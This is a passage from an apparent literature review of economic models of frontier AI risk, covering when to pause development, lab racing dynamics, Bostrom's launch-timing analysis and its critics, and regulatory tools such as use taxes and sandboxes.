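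Slower development increases the total state hazard, which accumulates for as long as the existing system is in place, but doesn't change the step hazards, which come from each advance. Suppose a company needs 18 months to reach its goal, with a state hazard of 0.02 a month and step hazards that add up to 0.3. Its cumulative hazard, H, is 0.66, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), or 48 percent. If it takes 36 months, H rises to 1.02 and the probability to 64 percent. The slower pace lowers the risk only if safety research during the extra time reduces H by more than 35 percent. A complete pause stops the step hazards while it lasts, but the state hazard of the existing system continues.

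### What one more month is worth

Safety research in Gan's model builds up knowledge that reduces all later hazards by the same proportion. Let m be the rate at which a month of research reduces them, A the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w the monthly hazard of standing still. A short pause of length d saves about mAd of later hazard and adds about wd of hazard during the pause. One more month of delay lowers the risk if

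mA > w.

In Gan's scenario, the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, or a cumulative hazard of ln 4 (1.386). The safety yield, m, is 0.086 a month. The first system is fairly safe, with a state hazard of 0.002 a month. A one-month pause at the start therefore removes 0.119 of hazard and adds 0.002, a net reduction of 0.117. This pause would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 72 percent, and a 12-month pause would lower it to 40 percent.

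The table applies the same test later in the 18 months of development, assuming that the company then continues exactly as it would have without the pause.

| Month in which the pause starts | Hazard still ahead | Saved per month of pause | Added per month of pause | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 6 | 1.344 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
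| 15 | 1.048 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.661 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

A pause raises the risk from just before month 16 onward, because by then the existing system is dangerous to keep running and there is less future hazard for new knowledge to reduce. At the start, a pause would lower the risk even if safety research were 50 times less productive, because standing still adds so little risk at that stage.

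These numbers follow from certain judgments, and none of them is an estimate. Gan took the judgments from the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. They include the 18 months, the 75 percent, and a 40 percent risk if outside assessors could cap what companies do. Gan translated that last figure into a 12-month pause at the start and chose the safety yield that produces the 40 percent. The 40 percent above is therefore an input to the model, not independent evidence that a year's pause would help that much. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe.

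If safety research achieved nothing, the case for slowing down would mostly disappear. Holding capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power, instead of half, would stretch development from 18 to 30 months and raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A 12-month pause at the start would still lower that probability by 4.7 points, because Gan assumes that computing power keeps growing during the pause. The company then advances faster afterward and spends less time at each dangerous level. This benefit would shrink, or turn into a harm, if a sudden burst of progress were itself dangerous.

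### A cap on danger and a limit on delay

A regulator might want to promise to cap the hazard in any month and to delay each level of capability by no more than a certain number of months. The limit on delay is meant to keep a rival developer from taking the lead. Gan shows that the regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough.

The ceiling in the scenario is 0.049 a month for three companies together. Without any safety knowledge, the final system would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Research would have to halve that hazard almost six times to reach the ceiling. If the company put all its computing power into safety research, it would learn only 2.7 times as fast as usual, because returns diminish, and each halving would take 2.9 months. Reaching the ceiling would therefore take at least 17.2 months.

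Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows another 12, so 30 months are available. Keeping both promises is possible only if safety research is at least 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as in the scenario.

| Productivity of safety research, relative to the scenario | Least time needed to meet the ceiling | Lowest ceiling that 30 months could allow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 months | 0.002 a month |
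| 0.75 | 23 months | 0.014 a month |
| 0.57 | 30 months | 0.050 a month |
| 0.5 | 34 months | 0.082 a month |
| 0.25 | 69 months | 0.48 a month |

A company that did only safety research for 30 months would meet this minimum but never develop the final system. Gan therefore constructs a plan that works. The company puts all its computing power into safety research for the first year, then follows the full-speed path exactly a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research gets the rest.

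This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as in the original scenario. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether some other plan would work. At 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with about 88 percent for full speed at the same productivity. In the original scenario, full speed carries a 75 percent risk.

Customers would get no service for the first 30 months, but they would lose only 13 percent of the value of five years of service, because computing power and quality are so much higher afterwards. If the regulator could be sure that research was as productive as in the scenario, a version with 7.5 months of initial research would reduce the loss to 4.1 percent and leave a risk of 8 percent.

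Most of the protection comes from the plan and little from the ceiling. Thirty months exactly at the ceiling would carry a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The plan also depends on early knowledge staying useful. If half of it no longer applied to the final system, the plan would need more productive research than in the scenario. A ceiling on hazard also requires measuring the hazard of a system that has not yet failed, which is much harder than checking how a company uses its chips.

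### Rules fixed in advance

A regulator could instead fix the shares of computing power. Development dates would then be predictable, but the risk would depend on how well safety research works. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks how much a regulator loses by choosing such a rule before learning how well the research works.

The comparison covers 13 possible technologies that differ in how productive safety research is, how much of the resulting knowledge carries over to stronger systems, and whether danger continues after development ends. In three of them, safety research also makes AI more capable. The regulator chooses one constant split of computing power for all 13 to minimize the largest excess risk.

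For the ten technologies where safety research does not advance capability, the risk under the fixed rule is within 0.28 percentage points of the risk under the best constant split a fully informed regulator could have picked. Better safety research lowers the risk but hardly changes which split is best. If safety research also advances capability, the gap is larger, up to 5.9 points in the main case. Development then finishes sooner and customers lose less, so an informed regulator could have chosen more safety research.

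A rule can be close to the best available and still leave a very high risk. In the main case, the chosen rule leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe if danger continues after development ends.

In most of these cases, when the safety research is done matters more than knowledge of the technology. Raising the safety share from 5 to 15 percent throughout development lowers the risk from 75 to 58 percent. Starting with more than a third and tapering off lowers it to 51 percent, with the same total loss to customers. Early safety research takes less computing power away from customers because there is less to divert, and its results protect nearly everything that follows.

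### The best launch date for people now alive

Bostrom, a philosopher, asks when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. He judges the outcome only by the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeded, new medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise their life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If it failed, everyone would die at once.

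A launch today would raise average life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, where p is the probability of failure. By this standard, people should accept a risk of up to 97 percent if the alternative is never launching. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be about 33 percent. Bostrom likens the choice to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

The limit is much lower if people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. They should then launch once p has fallen to

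p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, ρ the discount rate and r the rate at which safety research reduces p. A longer wait makes success more likely, but more people die before the launch. The model sets m₀ at 2.5 percent and m₁ at 0.07 percent. The table gives the best delay without discounting.

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
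|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2 years |

The best delay is short if safety improves very fast, because the work is soon done, and often if it improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little. Delays of the same length can leave very different risks at launch. In the model, launching is best at any risk below 69 percent if safety improves by 1 percent a year, but only below about 3 percent if it improves by 50 percent a year.

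Discounting lengthens the delays because distant centuries of extra life count for less. If the risk is 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, a 3 percent discount rate raises the best delay from zero to 29 years. People should launch earlier if life afterward would be much better as well as longer. But at the same discount rate, if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, they should still wait whenever it is above 34 percent, however good that life would be.

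People of different ages should want the technology adopted at different times. Suppose the risk of disaster is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Without discounting, someone with 10 years left to live should want a delay of four months, and someone with 60 years left should want a delay of almost 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favor earlier adoption, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

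### Pausing early or late

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. Before a system capable of superintelligence exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test the system itself and use it to help with safety research. Safety should then improve very fast for weeks or months and fast for perhaps another year, before the easier problems run out.

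Suppose that once the system exists, the risk falls at 70 percent a year for four months, then at 25 percent a year for a year, and then at 5 percent a year. With an initial risk of 20 percent and no discounting, the best pause is 16 months, which halves the risk to 10 percent. Sixteen months of research before the system existed, with the risk falling at 5 percent a year, would have lowered it only to 18.7 percent. With an initial risk of 5 percent, the best pause is four months.

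This is why Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. In many of the paper's scenarios, even speeding up the first stage is worthwhile because the productive period then starts sooner.

The length of the pause should also depend on test results. In one version of the model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. Someone who thinks a system's risk is equally likely to be 80 percent or 10 percent should, after the system passes one test, lower the probability that the risk is 80 percent from 50 percent to 18 percent. Such tests expose very dangerous systems, but they barely distinguish a risk of 10 percent from a risk of 20 percent.

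Gan's table seems to contradict this advice, since it shows the value of a pause falling over time and turning negative near the end. More productive late research explains only part of the difference. Gan also compares starting dates for a 12-month pause that moves all capability research into safety. Pausing at the start is best, lowering the risk from 75 to 15 percent, and it remains best if late research is three times as productive. The best starting date moves to month 9 only if half of the early knowledge becomes useless as well, and the final risk is then 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start.

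The larger disagreement is about how dangerous a finished system is before launch. In Bostrom's main model, a month of waiting adds only that month's ordinary deaths, about 0.2 percent of the population. In Gan's scenario, pausing just before the end carries a monthly hazard of 0.6 of losing control for good. If all the danger came from the final step, the remaining hazard would stay at 1.386 until launch and pausing would add none. Under Gan's test, the best time to pause would then be whenever research was most productive, which is Bostrom's conclusion. The case for a late pause therefore depends on developers being able to contain and study a very capable system safely.

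Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. An early pause that seems pointless could make people less willing to pause again when it would help. Development could move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, making progress explosive once it ends. The pause could also become permanent. A leading developer that uses part of its lead to pause avoids many of these problems, because its pause ends when a competitor catches up, but a small lead allows only a short pause.

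### Objections to Bostrom's standard

The narrow standard has attracted the most criticism. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that it leaves out future generations, although many people now alive care about them. Bostrom himself argued in earlier work that, if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction.

A small sacrifice for the sake of later generations allows a much longer delay and a much safer launch. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay for people now alive is eight months, and they launch at a risk of 19 percent. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy, they could wait almost 11 years and launch at a risk of about 6 percent.

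Bostrom told critics that he does not claim the standard is correct and would not endorse it all things considered. He defended the paper as a study of one part of a more complex moral view, and pointed out that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on the distant future. This is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, but it does not justify using the tables to choose a launch date, because the moral considerations left out could outweigh those included.

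Haggstrom also objects that the paper measures well-being instead of asking people what they want, and never mentions consent. He expects most people would refuse to take a large risk of being killed for a chance to live for a thousand years. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. The paper discusses people's concern for their relatives, but concludes that it roughly cancels out because the old care about the young and the young care about the old. This argument covers only relatives who are already alive.

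The paper says it considers only existing people and leaves the wider perspective for future work. Haggstrom calls this a kind of deniability clause, because it lets Bostrom distance himself from the paper's conclusions when they upset people. The complaint has some force, because the paper also says its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, yet offers the advice about harbours and berths as a possible practical upshot.

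A separate problem is that Bostrom, in a footnote, lets the probability of catastrophe stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, much as Jones does. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the remaining 3 percent 1,400 years each. The average would be 42 years, two more than without the launch, so launching would be better under the simple model. Bostrom's adjustment for the declining value of extra years, at the paper's middle value for that decline, lowers the acceptable share of deaths in this example only from 97 to 93 percent.

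The model's death rate is also too high for a short delay. It has 2.5 percent of people dying each year, or about 200 million. The paper's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, less than 0.8 percent of the population. The higher rate gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it stays the same every year, whereas most people alive today will die decades from now. With the actual rate, a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year would justify a delay of about 11 years instead of eight months, even if only people now alive counted. The justified delay would be somewhat shorter than 11 years because their death rate will rise as they age.

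Other critics asked why the paper treats superintelligence as almost the only route to much longer lives. Bostrom agreed that advances in longevity medicine, or in preserving people's bodies for later revival, would justify a longer wait, but noted that medical progress has been slow and that very few people choose preservation. In the paper's model, the best pause is longer if death rates fall sharply before launch, but the paper does not estimate how likely such a fall is.

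## Why firms adopt faster than society would choose

The planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model counts a sector's social damages, which are all the harm that the sector's use of the technology does after a disaster. A firm deciding for itself counts only its private damages, the part of that harm that it bears. If an attack through a company's AI system costs the company 10 million and its customers 15 million, the company has a reason to guard against only two-fifths of the loss. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a model of such breaches, finds that firms use AI at least as widely as society would choose, and may use it more widely.

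### When firms count only their own damages

Acemoglu and Lensman give each sector a single firm, which keeps all the sector's output as profit. The firm follows the planner's rule, except that its private damages, γ, replace the social damages, δ. A sector therefore adopts once the damage threshold passes γ instead of δ. Since γ is never larger than δ, no sector adopts later than it should.

In their illustration, private damages equal the square root of social damages. Firms in the mildest sector, where social damages are 1, bear all of the harm they cause, while firms in a sector with social damages of 4 bear half. The table uses growth of 2.6 percent.

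| Year | Sectors using it, planner's choice | Sectors using it, firms' choice |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 7% |
| 25 | 14% | 36% |
| 30 | 29% | 92% |
| 35 | 50% | 100% |
| 40 | 78% | 100% |

Firms and the planner both start adopting in year 18, but firms finish shortly after year 30, more than 12 years before the planner. With growth of 3.8 percent, firms finish in year 40 and the planner in year 59. So even firms that ignore much of the harm adopt more slowly when growth is close to the discount rate.

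Firms' adoption path is also steeper, because private damages are closer together than social ones. Sectors with social damages between 4 and 5 have private damages between 2 and 2.24, so a small rise in the threshold leads all of them to adopt. The sectors with the highest damages therefore adopt in quick succession at the end.

This haste lowers expected value only slightly. In units of one year of the old technology's initial output, the firms' path adds an expected 13.6, compared with 13.9 for the planner's. But if the disaster struck in year 31, the stuck sectors would do more than five times as much damage as on the planner's path. The loss in expected value grows if firms bear less of the harm. If private damages were 1 in every sector, all firms would adopt in year 18 and the expected gain would fall to 12.2.

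### The most harmful sector can go first

With square-root damages, sectors still adopt in the right order. But a sector that does great harm to society may bear very little of it. Acemoglu and Lensman mention social media, where AI-written disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms.

The damages below are invented, and everything else comes from the illustration with 2.6 percent growth.

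| Sector | Social damages | Private damages | Planner adopts | Firm adopts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | 1.5 | 1.5 | year 24 | year 24 |
| Hospitals | 3 | 2.5 | year 35 | year 32 |
| Social media | 5 | 1.1 | year 43 | year 20 |

Social media platforms adopt the technology first, although the planner would have them adopt it last. The expected gain from using the technology in that sector falls from 12.8 to 9.3. The problem would not show up in total adoption figures, because the same number of sectors could be using the technology on both paths.

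The model probably understates the harm in such cases. It assumes that private damages are at least as large as a firm's output, so every firm that can return to the old technology after a disaster does so. A platform that profits from disinformation would have no such reason to stop.

### When a rival gains from one's delay

Each firm in this model has its sector to itself, so it loses nothing to competitors by waiting, and the technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the firm does. The companies that develop AI, however, decide how fast it improves, and each can lose its lead to another. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both indicated that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too.

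Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds this rivalry to his model of capability and safety research. Three AI labs each choose a constant share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the business of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, one lab wins commercial leadership, a prize worth three times what each lab has whether or not it wins. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning, from one in three when all three are level to 55 percent when it is a year ahead of two level rivals.

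In Gan's model, racing labs devote half of their computing power to capability, which is full speed in his earlier model. They reach the goal in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule instead set one share for all the labs to maximize their combined expected profits, that share would be 0.06 percent, development would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent. That calculation leaves out what customers gain from AI and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe, so 69 months is not the best pace for society either.

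Under the common rule, the labs accept another month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025, the monthly discount rate. A racing lab slows down only if a month's delay by all three labs would lower the hazard by at least 33 times as much. A month's delay lowers its expected payoff by 0.25 percent through discounting, and by another 2.5 percent because its chance of winning the prize falls by about 1.7 percentage points, for a total of 2.75 percent. But a single lab's delay removes only a third of the hazard that a delay by all three would remove, so the joint delay would have to remove at least three times 0.0275, or about 0.083.

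### Dividing the blame between the prize and the shared hazard

Racing labs hurry because they compete for a prize and because each ignores the danger its research creates for the others. Gan removes these causes one at a time.

| What the labs respond to | Hazard a month's delay must remove | Computing power for capability | Time to the goal | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize, and only their own losses | 0.083 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
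| Prize, and everyone's losses | 0.028 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for speed, only their own losses | 0.0075 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the prize for speed first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent. That drop covers 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, so the prize seems to explain 91 percent of the gap. If the labs first count everyone's losses, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33 percent, and removing the prize afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over both orders, the prize's share of the gap is 65 percent.

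The two causes multiply, so neither order of removing them is correct. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the harm gives every reason to hurry, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to the harm. When Gan lowers the risk at full speed from 75 to 25 percent, the prize accounts for 69 percent of the gap if removed first, 20 percent if removed second and 44 percent on average.

Nobody measured how strongly the prize motivates labs. Gan assumed that labs would spend half of their computing power on capability, then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. His result therefore shows only that if labs race that fast towards a danger they know to be that large, something besides discounting and shared hazard must be driving them. If the risk at full speed were only 10 percent, a month's delay would remove about 0.006 of hazard at the assumed pace, and labs would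 race at least that fast even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, although Gan argues that the risk in his scenario of very rapid progress should be higher than a general estimate.

More competitors make the race faster. Two labs would take 28 months, with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, and four would take under 15 months, with an 81 percent chance. These figures assume that adding a lab does not by itself add danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical number of firms, all of them race to build artificial general intelligence even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. In that model, dividing an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed.

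### What one lab's restraint achieves

If one of the three labs adopts the common rule's pace by itself, its rivals cut the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If all three adopted that pace, the chance would fall to 6 percent, so one lab acting alone achieves about a quarter of that reduction.

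Most of that quarter comes from the careful lab's own work becoming safer. If its rivals did not respond, the risk would still fall to 61 percent. A small step by the careful lab makes rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab has in any case, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan sets the prize at exactly three times that amount, so a small step has no effect on them.

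Sharing every discovery immediately would remove both causes of the race. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance all of them together, so each would weigh the whole danger against its own gain from finishing sooner. In the model, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule without enforcement. Gan notes that real open releases come late, leave some research private and help foreign rivals, so they would not have the full effect.

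### Whether a greater danger slows the race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026, first released in December 2025) argues that rivals will not hold back, however bad the possible disaster. Its model has two players who can each deploy a general AI. Suppose, for example, that deployment costs 10 and has an 80 percent chance of success. Success is worth V to whoever deploys first and nothing to the other. If deployment fails, each player loses 200.

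The leader expects 0.8V − 40 − 10, and the follower expects −40. Leading is better than following when V exceeds 12.5, however large the loss from failure, because both players bear that loss equally. Deployment is profitable for the leader only if V exceeds 62.5, and for the two players together only if V exceeds 112.5. Between 12.5 and 62.5, each player would deploy despite expecting a loss. Tan calls this range the suicide region. Doubling the loss from failure to 400 raises the upper end of the range to 112.5 but leaves the lower end at 12.5.

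A player who thinks it is safer than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it believes the rival would succeed only 75 percent of the time, it expects to lose 50 by following. It should then deploy an AI of any positive value to keep the rival from going first, and in this case the race speeds up as the potential disaster gets worse.

The damage from failure does not affect the follower's decision because the rival will deploy at the same risk whether or not the follower holds back. If one player's restraint led the other to wait as well, neither would lose anything by waiting, and neither should deploy until V reached 62.5. Tan makes a similar point about nuclear war, where greater damage does deter a first strike because holding back preserves the peace. This difference between nuclear war and the AI race is an assumption of the model rather than a result.

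*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that observe and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, and danger arises when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. The other firm adds no danger. Suppose a year of development at top speed raises a firm's own profits by 20 percent and lowers its rival's by 10 percent, while safety knowledge advances at half that speed. Suppose also that once the leader is ahead of safety knowledge, the yearly chance of disaster is the same however large the gap.

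If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow 5 percentage points a year faster. Below a yearly hazard of 5 percent, both therefore prefer to race, and restraint cannot last. Between 5 and 10 percent, both would be better off keeping pace with safety, but each will hold back if it expects its rival to do so and race if it expects its rival always to race. Above 10 percent, permanent racing breaks down. The leader gains by slowing even if its rival does not, because there is no danger until the rival catches up.

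This kind of restraint protects the firms' profits, not society. In the example, both firms would accept a 4 percent yearly risk of disaster, however much the disaster would harm others. Restraint also depends on openness. If firms can see only the systems that their rivals have released, one of them can build a lead in secret. In the middle range, restraint then survives only if the delay between development and release is short.

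Rivalry can add danger even when firms have full information. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that can never resume development once they stop, and the danger ends when both have stopped. With one set of the paper's numbers, a firm without a serious rival stops when the hazard has slightly more than doubled, while two evenly matched firms continue until it has quadrupled. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, they may never stop.

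*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also finds that fear can restrain rivals, in this case two states for which racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the states consider losing control of AI bad enough compared with winning, each should pause even if the other races. If they consider it somewhat less bad, each should pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. A state that is behind may race while the leader pauses, because it sees a chance to overtake.

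The disagreement stems from different assumptions about what a rival does when one side holds back. In Tan's model, the rival deploys immediately. In Gan's, each lab chooses its pace once and cannot change it, so no lab can punish another for breaking a promise. Gan concludes partly for this reason that a voluntary pledge on speed would fail. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other's every move. This seems to better describe years of development in which companies can monitor one another, while Tan's model fits a final step that one side can take suddenly, leaving the other with nothing.

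### When firms adopt too slowly

Firms also ignore benefits to others, which can make them too cautious. According to *Networks* (2016), a survey of economic research, people generally do too little of what helps others and too much of what harms them, and adopting a technology can do either. Early users, for instance, create information that others can use, so each firm has a reason to let others go first, as in Keller and Rady's example.

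Another factor is the value that goes to customers. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that firms keep all output as profit. Suppose instead that customers receive half the yearly gain from the new technology before any disaster, while firms still bear the square root of social damages.

| Social damages | Planner adopts | Firm adopts, keeping the whole gain | Firm adopts, keeping half |
|---|---|---|---|
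| 1.5 | year 24 | year 21 | year 29 |
| 3 | year 35 | year 27 | year 35 |
| 5 | year 43 | year 31 | year 40 |

In the middle sector, the two errors happen to cancel, and the firm adopts when the planner would. The mild sector now adopts five years too late and the dangerous one still adopts three years too early, so the same economy can be too slow with its safest uses while being too fast with its most harmful ones.

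Bargaining can also discourage adoption. Suppose a supplier could spend 10 on a technology that lowers its production costs by 15. If its main customer then demanded a price cut of 12, the supplier would lose money by adopting. *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (2022) shows that a larger cost saving can make adoption less likely, because it gives the buyer more reason to press for a low price.

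In medicine, the people who decide whether to adopt a technology may lose income from it. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (2026) models providers who earn money by reviewing cases that AI could handle. Once AI displaces enough of these reviews, providers stop adopting it before patients get the full benefit, and this shortfall grows as the AI improves. When the AI is less capable and saves providers more than it costs them, they use it too much.

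Slow adoption is not in itself evidence of such failures. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that adoption among large American companies has more than quadrupled from 5 percent in 2022, with rapid growth in the technology sector and slow growth elsewhere. It attributes delays to the cost of building and running large models and to the difficulty of reorganizing work and retraining staff. A planner would face the same obstacles, so these delays don't show that firms are adopting more slowly than they should.

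## Taxes, sandboxes, approval and speed limits

Firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model adopt too early because they ignore part of the harm they do to others. A regulator could tax their use of the technology, temporarily bar some sectors from using it, approve products one by one, or cap how fast it spreads. A tax tailored to each sector requires the regulator to know the most.

### A tax for each sector

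A firm that counts only its private damages, γ, uses the new technology before a disaster if

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη[Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (γ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The planner's condition is the same except that social damages, δ, replace γ. Subtracting the firm's expected loss from the planner's leaves the amount that the firm ignores,

τ = μλη(δ − γ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N).

Acemoglu and Lensman describe a use tax, which a firm pays for each year it uses the technology before a disaster. The tax works like an insurance premium and equals that year's chance of getting stuck times the present value of the harm that a stuck sector would do to others. A firm that pays it adopts the technology exactly when the planner would.

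The table's middle column applies the formula to the most harmful sector in the illustration with 2.6 percent growth, where social damages are 5 and private damages are the square root of 5. The last column gives a single tax for all sectors.

| Year | Tax on the most harmful sector, as a share of its output | Single tax for all sectors, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | none needed |
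| 10 | 65% | none needed |
| 20 | 42% | 1% |
| 30 | 26% | 7% |
| 40 | 16% | 12% |
| 43 | 14% | 14% |

No firm in the most harmful sector ever pays a 99 percent tax. In year 0 the new technology has no lead over the old one, so the firm would not use it even without a tax. The tax starts to matter around year 31, when an untaxed firm would adopt. The tax is then about a quarter of output, and it delays adoption by another 12 years, to year 43. By then the technology's lead is worth 23 percent of output, enough to cover the firm's own expected loss of 9 percent and a tax of 14 percent.

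As a share of output, the tax always shrinks while no disaster occurs, because it is proportional to the belief that the technology is harmful. The amount of money is a different matter, since output keeps growing. The tax bill changes each year at the rate

g_N − λ(1 − μ).

The bill rises with the technology's quality, because a better technology would do more damage, and falls as people grow more confident. Once the belief is close to zero, the bill's growth rate is g_N − λ, so it falls toward zero only if the hazard rate exceeds the technology's growth rate. With the figures above, the bill falls by 1.4 percent a year at first and eventually by 2.4 percent a year. If the hazard rate were 2.5 percent instead of 5, the bill would grow forever, even though the planner would want every sector to use the technology by year 51.

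To set these taxes, a regulator has to know social and private damages in every sector, as well as the belief, the hazard rate and the degree of irreversibility. The tax rate is also very sensitive to the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. Raising the discount rate from 4 to 5 percent lowers the initial tax on the most harmful sector from 99 to 58 percent of output. Raising the growth rate to 3.8 percent instead increases the tax to 691 percent. Few governments could defend a tax that depends so strongly on two long-run forecasts.

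### One tax for every sector

A single tax rate for the whole economy needs less detail. It can still produce the planner's path if sectors with higher social damages also have higher private damages, as they do when private damages are the square root of social ones. The regulator then sets the rate for whichever sector is about to adopt. The last column of the table rises over time while the sector's own tax falls, because each sector to adopt does more uncounted harm than the one before.

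The mildest sector bears all its own harm, so a tailored tax would charge it nothing. Under the single tax, it pays 14 percent of its output in year 43. In the model, the sector still gains enough to keep using the technology, so the payment does no damage. A real tax of that size could drive out firms with thinner margins.

A single tax fails if firms adopt in the wrong order, because it can delay every firm's adoption but can't change the order. Every firm pays the same amount, so the firm with the lowest private damages still adopts first, whatever the rate.

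In the previous section's invented three-sector economy, social media had the highest social damages, 5, but private damages of only 1.1, so platforms adopted first when they should have adopted last. Any tax low enough for accounting firms to adopt is also low enough for platforms. If the three sectors are equally large, the best single tax therefore delays all of them until year 36, when they adopt together. That is 12 years too late for accounting firms and still seven years too early for platforms.

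In their appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman show that the same thing happens whenever private and social damages rank in opposite order. The best single tax then amounts to banning everyone from adopting the technology until a set date. In the main illustration, that date would be year 35, and the ban would leave society only very slightly worse off than the planner's sequence.

### The model sandbox

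Acemoglu and Lensman's regulatory sandbox lets sectors adopt the technology freely if their social damages are below a chosen threshold, and bars the others until a set date. It has little in common with the supervised test schemes that the EU calls sandboxes. It improves on the single tax because the regulator sorts sectors by the harm they do to society and can make more harmful sectors adopt later.

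| Rule | Accounting adopts | Hospitals adopt | Social media adopts | Average expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | year 24 | year 32 | year 20 | 12.7 |
| Best single tax | year 36 | year 36 | year 36 | 13.6 |
| Sandbox that bars social media until year 43 | year 24 | year 32 | year 43 | 13.8 |
| Planner | year 24 | year 35 | year 43 | 13.8 |

Gains are again measured in years of the old technology's initial output. The sandbox recovers 99 percent of what society loses without regulation, although hospitals still adopt three years early. Adding a tax of about 4 percent of output from year 32 would delay adoption by hospitals and reproduce the planner's path.

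Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some sandbox is always better than no regulation if every firm bears less than the full harm. The first firm above the line that wants to adopt ignores some of the harm, so it wants to adopt before society should let it, and making it wait a little longer is a gain. The regulator should extend the wait until the harm from sectors that would still enter too early no longer outweighs the benefits that other barred sectors are missing. Raising the line leaves only the more harmful sectors barred, so the best wait never gets shorter.

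To decide which sectors to restrict, the regulator has to know roughly which could do the most harm, but not what losses firms would bear themselves. If it gets the ranking wrong, the policy can backfire. A regulator that mistook accounting for the dangerous sector and barred it until year 43 would lower the average gain to 12.4, less than with no rule.

### Charging for harm after it happens

The regulator could avoid estimating damages in advance by waiting until harm occurs and then charging the firm for it. Acemoglu and Lensman set this option aside, partly because firms in their model already stop using the technology after a disaster wherever they can. The charge would not change how they use the technology by then, so firms may not believe the regulator would impose it.

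Guerreiro and colleagues study such charges in a model with one AI developer and many households. The developer chooses how novel its algorithm will be, and a more novel algorithm has less predictable side effects. It can test the algorithm on a small group or release it to everyone at once, and can withdraw it later. The developer suffers from the side effects like any other member of the public but ignores their effect on everyone else. If it has to pay for all the harm to others, its interests match society's, so it makes the right choices about design, testing and release.

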